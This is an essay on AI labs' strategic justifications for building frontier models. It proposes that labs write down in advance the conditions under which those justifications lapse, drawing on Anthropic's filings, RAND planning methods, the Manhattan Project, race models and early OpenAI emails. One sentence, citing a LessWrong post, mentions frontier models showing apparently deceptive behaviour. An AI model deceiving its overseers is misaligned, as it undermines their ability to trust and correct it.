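# Expiry conditions for an AI lab's founding strategic justification

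## The arguments labs gave for building frontier AI

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models. The founders of several of these companies thought from the start that such systems might one day cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. They went ahead anyway, arguing that the technology was coming whatever they did, so it was better for a careful group to be among those building it. A lab's founding justification is the reason it gives for why it, in particular, should build frontier models despite the danger it sees in them. Because that reason depends on circumstances, it can be sound in one year and unsound a few years later.

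This tension appears in the papers that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed on 26 October 2026 for its initial public offering. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a warning from the filing's nearly 100 pages of risk factors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly". Anthropic added that it could not assure investors that its efforts to address those risks would succeed. The newspaper also reported estimates that the offering would value the company at up to $2 trillion.

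### The labs

Google DeepMind is the oldest of the five companies most relevant here. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain in 2023. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google. OpenAI has since converted into a public benefit corporation (NYU Law, 2026), whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' returns.

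Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), Anthropic raised $124 million in its first announced round that May, and investors valued it at $965 billion five years later. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023. Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in 2024.

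### Anthropic's justification in its own words

Anthropic summarizes its reasoning in *Claude's Constitution*, a document first published in January 2026 that describes the values the company tries to train into its models. Anthropic concedes that its position is "peculiar" because it thinks AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet is building it. It denies that this is a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet". It argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to "cede that ground to ...".

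Anthropic claimed that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have a careful lab at the frontier than not to have one. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reported the same passage as an argument that powerful AI is unavoidable, but Anthropic's sentence has that only as a condition. The claim gives the company a reason to build frontier models only while the condition is true. If the condition turned out to be false, it would not follow that building them was wrong, but Anthropic would need another reason to do it.

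"Regardless" is also ambiguous. It could mean regardless of what Anthropic does, which depends on whether rivals would fill the gap if one company stepped back. It could also mean regardless of what anyone does, including governments, a much stronger claim that a working international agreement would refute. The company's argument for taking part needs only the weaker reading, which gives it no grounds to treat a collective halt as impossible.

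Anthropic grants that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. It describes its strategy as a bet that taking part and trying to shape the technology is better than abstaining. By the company's own account, then, the justification applies to a poorly coordinated world, so it is reasonable to ask what Anthropic would do if coordination improved.

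Anthropic's legal purpose states no explicit condition for developing AI. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 certificate of incorporation, which commits the corporation "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". In Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for the share sale, the last part has become "the long-term benefit of humanity". Both versions make developing AI the purpose, and neither includes an instruction to stop if directors conclude that the bet has gone bad, though directors could cite the word "responsibly" to argue for stopping.

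### Four arguments and what each one needs

Labs usually combine four arguments, but it helps to consider them separately because each depends on a different factual premise.

The constitution's sentence is a replacement argument: if this lab stopped, a less careful one would take its place. This is right only if another lab could fill the gap at about the same time and would be less careful. If the withdrawal of one strong lab would delay powerful AI by several years, abstaining would give more time for safety research and lawmaking, which may be worth more than one more careful builder. If the remaining labs are equally careful, the world loses little when one of them leaves. A new lab also bids for chips and researchers and ships products that its rivals feel they must answer, so it may speed up the race it gave as its reason for entering.

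Anthropic seems to reason about slowing down in the same way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators on its own initiative, but would slow down only if the whole industry agreed to.

A separate argument, about research access, is that nobody can make advanced AI safe without working on it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states this most fully and calls it "a major reason Anthropic exists". It argues that the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, work only on large models. It adds that researchers need to see how a method's behaviour changes with scale, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence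 of it. In a footnote, Anthropic argues that renting access to another company's model is not enough, because studying a model's internal workings or retraining it requires systems developed in-house.

That last step is the weakest. The footnote is right that an ordinary paid connection does not let a researcher look inside a model, but it does not follow that the researcher's employer must train the model. If a lab shared its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with outside scientists under tight security, either voluntarily or because a government required it, those scientists would have most of the access the footnote describes. Anthropic writes that one could imagine safety research succeeding on smaller models, but says it does not believe that this is the actual situation.

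The argument also pushes a lab to keep building more capable systems, because the frontier keeps moving. *The Checklist*, a plan by an Anthropic safety researcher, says the safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology", so a shortage of computing power or a botched training run counts as a safety problem. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it must avoid accelerating dangerous technology, but also avoid so much caution that the most safety-minded researchers only study systems far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act but did not say at what point one risk would outweigh the other.

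The influence argument is that frontier labs can shape law and industry norms in ways outsiders cannot. Anthropic writes in its constitution that commercial success lets it do frontier research and have more effect on policy and industry norms. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the independent body that elects part of the company's board, connects this argument to a "race to the top", the hope that labs will copy a competitor's good safety practices. Anthropic says its ability to foster such a race depends on being technically and commercially viable.

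The argument that building frontier AI gives a lab useful influence over industry norms and regulation depends on two conditions. Rivals and legislators must respond to a frontier lab more than they would to a well-informed university or charity, and the lab must use its standing to push for stricter rules even when those rules would cost it money. The first is hard to measure, because a norm that spreads after a lab adopts it might have spread anyway. The second gets harder to meet as the company grows, because higher revenue gives it more to lose from regulation. Interviewed about the share sale in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said she expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". The same report cites experts who think Anthropic's governance arrangements give it wide leeway in how it measures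 its benefit to society.

The last argument, the lead argument, is that a careful lab that is ahead can use its lead for safety. A lead is the distance to the nearest rival, best given in months. If a lab is six months ahead and takes four extra months to test a model, it is still first by two months. If the testing takes eight months, the lab falls to second place unless its rivals also slow down. The argument therefore assumes that the lead is longer than the delay safety requires, and that the lab would actually use it for safety. Each month of lead can be used only once, so after four months of testing, the lab starts its next model with a lead of two months. Anthropic has since written a test of this kind, a "significant lead", into its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the published policy on when its models need stronger safeguards.

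The lead argument is in tension with the replacement argument. If a lab has a twelve-month lead, its withdrawal would delay the frontier by up to twelve months, or longer if rivals had been copying its methods, so it cannot also claim that withdrawing would change nothing. A lab with no lead can fairly say that others would replace it, but it has no margin to use up. Anyone who relies on both arguments has to explain how large the lead is, and why it is large enough for the first argument but small enough for the second.

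Some critics reject all four arguments. They hold that nobody may build something likely to kill large numbers of people merely because someone else would otherwise build it, just as a murder is no more acceptable because a second person was ready to commit it. On that view the founding justification was never valid, so no change in rivals or lead times could make it expire. Defenders answer that the comparison fails because the outcome may be the same, or worse, if the careful party abstains. This disagreement is about ethics, and the question of expiry arises for people who accept that the four arguments could justify a lab if their premises were true.

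### What an expiry condition is

An expiry condition is a state of the world, named in advance, in which a lab's founding justification would no longer hold. Two examples are "if our closest competitors adopt safeguards as strict as ours, the replacement argument no longer applies to us" and "if outside researchers can study frontier models as deeply as our own staff can, we no longer need to train them for research". Turning either into a usable test takes more work, starting with a way to measure how strict safeguards are or how deeply outsiders can study a model.

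Saying in advance when a lab's justification would no longer hold matters because, by then, many people may have a stake in the lab continuing. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If its original justification failed, its staff, investors and customers would all have reasons to find a new one. The new one might be perfectly good, but without an earlier statement to compare it with, an outsider could not tell a considered change of mind from a rationalisation.

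Anthropic's early writing comes closest to an expiry condition in discussing a premise beneath all four arguments, that careful work can make advanced AI safe. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic described a "pessimistic" scenario in which safety is essentially unsolvable and "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". The company's role would then be to gather the evidence and warn others. Anthropic said that the failure of its own efforts to find better safety techniques would be a sign of this scenario, but it did not say how much failure, over how many years, would count. It also warned that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot", which is a good reason to settle such details early.

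People often mistake capability thresholds for expiry conditions. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that calls for stronger safeguards. In the same essay, Anthropic announced plans for commitments "to only develop models beyond a certain capability threshold" if it could meet safety standards, and its Responsible Scaling Policy grew out of that idea. A threshold applies to one model at a time. A lab could follow such a policy perfectly even after three equally careful rivals had made its presence at the frontier unnecessary. A model could also cross a threshold, delaying its release for months, while every premise of the founding justification stayed true.

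A resignation expresses one person's judgement, often mixed with private reasons, and does not bind the employer. OpenAI went on training larger models after Anthropic's founders left. A resignation can still be evidence that a premise of the lab's founding justification has failed, particularly if the person said beforehand what would make them leave.

The third is an achieved goal. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five "pillars" worded as if already achieved, including "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" and "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law". These describe success, whereas an expiry condition may describe something the lab would hate, such as falling a year behind or losing every argument in the legislature. The same outcome can be both, however. If safe practice were universal and enforced by law, there would be no careless developer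 to take Anthropic's place, and the replacement argument would lapse because the company had got what it wanted. The web page that presents the pillars does not say what would then happen to Anthropic's frontier work.

Two questions apply to each lab. Did the lab, or anyone holding it to account, ever write down a condition under which its reason for building frontier models would no longer hold? If that condition came close to being met, did the lab do what it had written?

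## How to write a condition that would end such an argument

An expiry condition should be clear enough that even people who dislike the result have to admit it has been met. Two existing methods help. RAND, a research institute that advises the American military, developed a way to find the assumptions a plan depends on. Writers on AI policy developed the if-then commitment, which supplies a sentence form for the condition.

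*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky's essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, describes conditional promises about dangerous abilities in AI models. Once a model can do some dangerous thing, its developer must have a matching safeguard ready, and will delay deployment if it does not. Karnofsky, who later defended Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that the main advantage of this form is that people can adopt it without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. They only have to agree on what a certain situation would require.

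That advantage carries over to a lab's reason for existing. A founder who is sure that rivals are reckless and a critic who thinks they are no more reckless than the founder can both agree that the replacement argument lapses once rivals' safeguards match the lab's. They disagree about whether that has happened, but they can investigate it. But both halves of the usual commitment have to change. The "if" half has to describe the lab's circumstances, and the "then" half has to address whether the lab should keep building frontier models at all.

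A sentence of that kind still leaves a good deal open, such as who decides whether safeguards match. A usable condition has seven parts:

1. The premise is the factual claim that the justification needs.
2. The indicator is the quantity or event that people will watch to see whether the premise still holds.
3. The trigger is the value of the indicator at which something has to happen.
4. The judge is the person or body that decides whether the indicator has reached the trigger.
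5. The review date is when the judge must decide, whether or not anyone has raised the matter.
6. The consequence is what the lab does next.
7. The amendment rule sets out how the lab may change any of the other six.

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a good case to try these on. Many of its scientists justified the work much as an AI lab justifies its founding. They believed a terrible weapon was coming anyway, so it was better for their side to have it first. Their main premise failed before the work was finished, and nobody had written down what should happen if it did.

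### The premise

RAND's method checks a plan that already exists. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans, and counts it as important only if its negation would lead to significant changes in them. Dewar's later book of the same name (2002) calls such assumptions "load-bearing". The US Army's assumption that it would fight alongside allies was not load-bearing, because although the Army had spent a great deal preparing for this, its plans would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the whole plan depended on them.

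Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to look for assumptions in statements that express a choice. An army that decides to stress attack over defence must believe something that makes attack the better option. A promise to train excellent soldiers is no help, because no army would plan to train bad ones. "We will develop AI responsibly" has the same problem. "We will train models at the frontier instead of a year behind it" is more useful, because a sensible lab could choose to stay a year behind, and a lab that rejects that option must believe it has some disadvantage. When the RAND team went through one Army plan this way, they found 23 assumptions, eight of which the planners had never stated. Dewar and colleagues thought unstated assumptions were the hardest to find and the most likely to be worth finding.

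Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who began bomb research in Liverpool and moved to Los Alamos in early 1944, had an unusually exact premise for his work. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him as saying that the Allies needed a bomb solely to make sure that Germany would not use one, and that he never imagined using it even against the Germans. His fear was reasonable because German scientists had been the first to split uranium, and many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

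The project's managers did not necessarily share that premise. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt betrayed. People can work on the same plan for years with different premises, so a lab should publish its premises in words specific enough for a new employee to tell whether they agree.

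### The indicator and the trigger

RAND calls a warning sign a signpost, which Dewar and colleagues define as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". They want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, but admit that ambiguity is often difficult to avoid. In one of their imagined futures, the United Nations replaces the United States as the world's policeman. Neither one peacekeeping mission nor seven in a row would prove that this had happened, so planners would have to decide what mixture of evidence for and against it should count. Likewise, the passage of one law that a lab supported or opposed is only weak evidence for or against its influence over policy.

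Other signposts are much more specific. Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices held up. Prices might collapse if relations with the Soviet Union improved and Europe dropped its informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners listed the politicians and economists who might lead a Soviet opening, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Agenbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Agenbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

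Dewar and colleagues asked military experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, with ten yes-or-no questions to ask before saying what the Army's job now was. A lab's founders could try the same exercise with five years. They might ask whether any rival tests its models before release as strictly as the lab does, whether an outside scientist can retrain a frontier model without joining a company, or whether the lab has ever successfully lobbied for a law that cost it money. If a "yes" would change a founder's mind about the lab, the question contains an indicator.

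For the Manhattan Project, the obvious indicator was evidence of a German bomb programme on an industrial scale. Nobody set a trigger based on it, and the historian Alex Wellerstein shows on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, how long the question of a German bomb stayed open as a result. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was going nowhere. In February 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the Allies were probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In late November Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos mission to seize German laboratories and papers behind the invading armies, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945. Depending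 on how much proof one wanted, the premise could be said to have failed at any point over about sixteen months.

A trigger should come with a standard of proof, so that people can see beforehand whether any evidence could meet it. In January 1944 Groves agreed with the British that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but wrote that he could not treat this as final while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. It made sense to ask for a lot of proof when a mistake could lose a war, but a standard close to certainty meant that the premise of a German atomic threat could not officially fail until Germany had surrendered. Similarly, "we cannot be certain that every rival has matched our safeguards" sounds like "no rival has matched our safeguards", but a lab could go on asserting the first claim indefinitely.

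### The judge and the review date

Groves was a poor choice of judge because he ran the project that the answer might end. Wellerstein observes that the uncertainty was convenient for him. Groves also controlled who heard the evidence. In a comment on one of Wellerstein's posts, Stan Norris wrote that Groves tried to limit what the scientists knew about Germany to keep them working. Rotblat found out because his friend James Chadwick, who headed the British team, saw intelligence reports and told him.

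Dewar and colleagues expected that planners would need people outside their organisation to watch some signposts, such as intelligence officers to track foreign weapons. AI labs could also use outside judges, but every likely judge has a weakness. Directors who own no shares still depend on managers for information. A government institute can come under political pressure, and a panel of critics may want to find that the condition has been met. The lab should therefore also publish the evidence the judge used, as far as security allows, so that others can reach their own view.

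A review date stops a premise from lapsing without a decision. Between February and June 1944, Stimson changed the tense in which he described the race, and no one had to decide whether the project should change too. RAND's version of a review date is the planning horizon, the furthest date a plan covers. Dewar and colleagues point out that without a horizon every assumption is vulnerable, since anything may change eventually. AI labs should probably tie reviews to events as well as dates, because a yearly review could miss two generations of models. For example, they could require a review before each training run much larger than the last.

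### The consequence and the amendment rule

Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb program, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He was the only scientist to leave. *The Early Days of Pugwash*, in *Physics Today*, records that the project's pace continued "undiminished" even after Hitler's defeat.

Rotblat later listed the reasons colleagues had given him for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity, because people wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought even these people were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how their work was used. Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's research division,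 remembered an intense discussion of why they were still building a bomb when the war was virtually won. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), a compilation of such remarks, quotes him as saying he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany fell. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* adds that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was unwilling to discuss the morality of the bomb with him.

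Some of the new reasons may have been good. Ending the war with Japan sooner was a serious aim, and a person could decide on reflection that it justified the work. But it changed the bomb's purpose from deterring a nuclear rival to first use against a country that had no bomb. The project needed a point at which somebody had to admit that the original reason no longer applied and defend the new one separately.

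Historians doubt that the German news fully explains Rotblat's departure. He told the story publicly only after forty years, and *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) warns that it omits personal matters of some importance. *The "Doubts" of General Groves* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues the British pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to give up Polish nationality, Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home, and it suited Chadwick to have only British citizens on his team. Norris noted that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the remark about the Soviets, and thought the German news a likelier cause than the remark.

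The dates are uncertain too. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat insisted that Chadwick had told him in October 1944, which surprised the interviewer because the Alsos findings came later. October is possible, given what British intelligence already believed. But Rotblat also remembered reaching Los Alamos in January, while OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a history from the US Department of Energy, dates his landing in New York to mid-February. A note written in 1943 saying what would make him leave would have settled most of this. Security officers also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so the colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A lab's condition should therefore require it to announce that the trigger has been reached, so that others have a chance to reconsider.

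RAND's last two steps help with choosing a consequence. Shaping actions try to keep an assumption true or make it fail, while hedging actions prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails. A lab that lobbies for safety laws to preserve its influence is shaping. It would be hedging if it planned how to support its researchers by testing other companies' models in case it stopped training its own. Labs do plenty of shaping, but without some hedging the consequence may be so painful that no judge will ever impose it.

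The consequence can also come in stages. Closing the company because of one indicator would be rash, but a promise to "review our strategy" commits the lab to almost nothing. A middle course is to reverse the burden of proof. Once the trigger is reached, the lab starts no larger training run until it has published a new justification and the judge has accepted it. The amendment rule has to stop the lab from avoiding this pause by rewriting the condition. It could require several months' notice, keep the old wording in force meanwhile, and forbid any change to a condition after its trigger is reached.

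The table drafts such a condition for the Manhattan Project. The wording is hypothetical.

| Part | What someone might have written in 1942 |
|---|---|
| Premise | Germany may build an atomic bomb before the war in Europe ends. |
| Indicator | Signs of industrial uranium or plutonium production in Germany, and the movements of its leading physicists. |
| Trigger | After a year of searching, British and American intelligence both judge a German bomb improbable. |
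| Judge | A small panel that includes a scientist and an official with no command over the project. |
| Review date | Every six months, and on the day Germany surrenders. |
| Consequence | The panel informs the senior scientists, and weapon work pauses unless the President approves a new purpose within sixty days. |
| Amendment rule | A new purpose, such as use against Japan, needs its own written premise and trigger. |

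Under this wording, the panel might have had to act in the first half of 1944, about a year before anyone was certain. Many people would call that reckless in wartime, but they could have argued for a stricter trigger in 1942, when the dispute would have been about evidence and nobody had a nearly finished bomb to protect.

### How much a premise can weaken

Most of the premises behind a lab are matters of degree. A rival can be slightly less careful, or influence can fall by half. A simple formula helps to show how far each can slip before the case for building fails:

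net benefit = p × (rival's risk − lab's risk) + influence + research − acceleration

Here p is the chance that this lab's model is the decisive one, the one whose safety settles whether a catastrophe happens. The two risks are the chance of catastrophe if the decisive model comes from the rival that would replace the lab, and the chance if it comes from the lab itself. Influence is the reduction in risk that the lab achieves through policy, and research is the reduction it achieves through safety work that others use. Acceleration is the extra risk it causes by speeding up the race. Everything except p is in percentage points of catastrophic risk.

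Suppose that p is 0.2, the rival's risk is 10 points and the lab's is 8. Influence is worth 0.3 points, research 0.2, and acceleration costs 0.6. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The net benefit is 0.2 × (10 − 8) + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.6 = +0.3 points, so by this reckoning the world is slightly safer with the lab than without it. Several changes would bring the benefit to zero:

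| Case | p | Risk gap | Influence | Research | Acceleration | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Influence disappears | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rival becomes nearly as careful | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Lab falls behind | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Three small changes together | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

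In the last row, the argument no longer holds even though no premise has failed. The rival is still less careful and the lab still has most of its influence. A lab with one condition for each of its four arguments could pass all four at that point, so it also needs a condition on the total, even if the judge can only estimate it roughly.

The formula is very sensitive to the lab's estimate of its own risk. If staff believe the risk is 8 when it is really 9.5, the benefit is already gone, and an error of 1.5 points is small for a guess of this kind. This is a good reason to base triggers on things people can check, such as the length of safety testing or the access outside evaluators get, and to use the formula to decide which of them matter most.

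The terms also change together, since a lab that falls behind has a lower p and may become less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Players in a game risk much less than a company does, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the direction is plausible. If the direction holds for labs, a lab cannot treat its own 8 points as fixed when it imagines falling behind.

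The formula has no separate term for a lead over rivals, because a lead affects several terms. A longer lead raises p and, if the lab spends it on testing, lowers the lab's risk, but it also increases the acceleration cost. A positive result means only that the lab's presence is better than its absence. It doesn't settle whether anyone should accept a risk of 8 points, and a lab could satisfy the formula every year while the total danger grew.

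### What another competitor does to the race

The acceleration term is the hardest to estimate, but a mathematical model gives one reason to think it might be large. In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman asked what happens when several teams race to build the first transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the set-up. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e, the enmity, measures how much teams mind losing. A disaster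 is worth 0 to every team.

In the version where every team knows every other team's capability, the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap, Δ, and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it accepts defeat, its payoff is (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is the better option whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if the gap is larger than e, and wins.

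More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the best two. If e and μ are both 1, the average gap is 1/(n + 1), so the chance of disaster is n/(n + 1), which is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If μ is 4, so that skill counts for more than cutting corners, the chances are 23% and 45%. Extra teams also raise the risk when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams raise the risk if μ is low but can lower it if μ is high. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five is more likely to be strong enough to take every precaution and still win.

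This makes a new lab's position more important than its good intentions. In the full-information version, a lab that enters in third place changes nothing, but one that enters just behind the leader reduces the leader's safety level even if it never wins. The founders of a careful lab could reply that the model assumes every team will cut corners when that is to its advantage, and that theirs would refuse. A lab that credibly refused would put no pressure on the leader, but it would win only if its own lead were larger than e, so in most races its p would be small. The replacement argument depends on a lab that is both very careful and likely to build the decisive AI model, and in the race model such a lab needs a long lead.

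Newer models of AI competition complicate this but don't reverse it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting the industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace when they can hide their capabilities. None of these models gives a realistic percentage for an actual lab, but they suggest two indicators for the acceleration term that anyone can follow: the number of developers near the frontier, and the leader's head start over the second developer in months.

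### Why the wording has to come early

Sunk costs are the usual reason for fixing conditions early, but the problem goes beyond reluctance to waste money. Late in a project, most of the money has been spent, so even a fairly weak reason can justify finishing. Much of the harm has also been done. Suppose the lab in the example has already caused 0.4 of its 0.6 points of acceleration damage, and this can't be undone. Its net benefit from now on is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 = +0.7, more than double the original figure, because it has already made the race worse. This calculation is right for deciding what to do next, but it can't show whether founding the lab was justified or whether a similar lab should start now. A condition written at the beginning still takes the original total into account.

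Judges with a stake in the outcome are a problem at the start of a project too. In the summer of 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the bomb work in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine, but notes that he had no access to intelligence about Germany and that the warning served his aim of speeding up the American programme. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding to give their bomb work lower priority. Writing the condition early records the claim while few careers depend on it, so that others can check it later, but it does not remove this kind of bias.

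A lab can also replace its reasons easily. If it uses four arguments and loses one, it can rely more on the other three, and people outside may not notice. Dewar (2002) describes a similar process inside organisations. After a plan succeeds, its original assumptions become so routine that people stop noticing them, and they become impossible to challenge because everybody accepts them.

Critics sometimes try to write the missing condition after the fact. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines what a cautious person would have written in 2020, for example that development should pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met such conditions, and that companies should behave as though they had made the promise. The exercise helps people notice how much they have come to tolerate. It is weak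 as an accusation, because a critic writing today can choose a condition that events have already met, and a company can fairly answer that it never agreed to it.

The strongest objection is that AI changes too fast for rules written years ahead. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that releasing risk-management practices early and then improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk at a satisfactory pace. He was writing about safety practices, but the point also applies to expiry conditions. Founders in 2015 could hardly have guessed which measures of capability or care would be useful ten years later. A badly chosen trigger could shut a useful lab, or reassure everyone for years while the lab's founding premise failed unnoticed.

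This is a good argument against rigid indicators, but not against writing anything down. Dewar and colleagues designed their method for very uncertain times and thought it became more useful as uncertainty grew. Some parts of a condition also stay useful longer than others. "Our rivals are less careful than we are" will mean much the same in ten years, whereas a particular test of carefulness may be worthless in two. A lab can therefore make the premise, the judge and the consequence hard to change, and let the judge replace an indicator at each review, provided the judge publishes readings from both the old and new indicators. If an indicator stops working and nobody can agree on a substitute, the premise should count as unproven, because otherwise the lab would gain from having no working measure.

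## Labs founded as counterweights: OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and answered "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hold its technology for the world through a non-profit. The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own posts.

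OpenAI's founding justification was the replacement argument with Google as the named rival, which makes it easier to test than most later versions. It held if Google would otherwise have built advanced AI first and would have been a worse owner of it than OpenAI. It would weaken once another capable lab besides Google was at least as careful as OpenAI, because OpenAI would then be one more competitor instead of the only alternative.

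When the founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, their argument for it no longer mentioned Google. They wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and that they hoped OpenAI would become one. That wording calls for only one such institution, so the case for OpenAI would lapse if another lab became one first. It would also lapse if OpenAI fell too far behind to count as leading.

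### How many rivals would have been enough

In the emails from 2015 to early 2018, none of the founders said how many rivals would be enough, or described a lab whose success would make OpenAI unnecessary. They were much clearer about what they feared. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who ran OpenAI's engineering and research, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

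Brockman came closest to giving a number in March 2016, while answering questions from a *Wired* fact checker. He wrote that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. "Many" is too vague to serve as a trigger, and he was writing about AI systems in people's hands, all of which one company could supply.

The founders did enforce a different condition, which concerned who should control OpenAI, not when it should stop. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between with Musk, noted in August 2017 that Brockman and Sutskever would not negotiate on the requirement that no single person have absolute control of AGI and that power over the company be spread out after two or three years. When they decided that Musk's terms for a for-profit company left him a path to such control, they told him so. They also admitted that they had nearly let the point go because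 the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, and he resigned from the board the following February.

In another email, from July 2017, Brockman set out a path for OpenAI with three stages: a research non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". The last stage would have ended OpenAI's role as a private builder, but Brockman gave no trigger for it in the published text. The next lines are redacted, so he may have written more about it.

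In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that the argument could also fail if OpenAI was too weak to be a counterweight. If it could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, he wrote, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and use it at a larger scale. He estimated that DeepMind alone had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power. Musk agreed, and in December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to Google, without a dramatic change in its execution and resources, at "0%. Not 1%." He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

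Musk's ultimatum is the only condition in the emails with an amount, a deadline and a consequence. OpenAI stayed in the race, and his pessimism now looks mistaken. But he had allowed for a dramatic change in resources, and Associated Press' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* describes such a change, in which Microsoft invested billions of dollars after he left.

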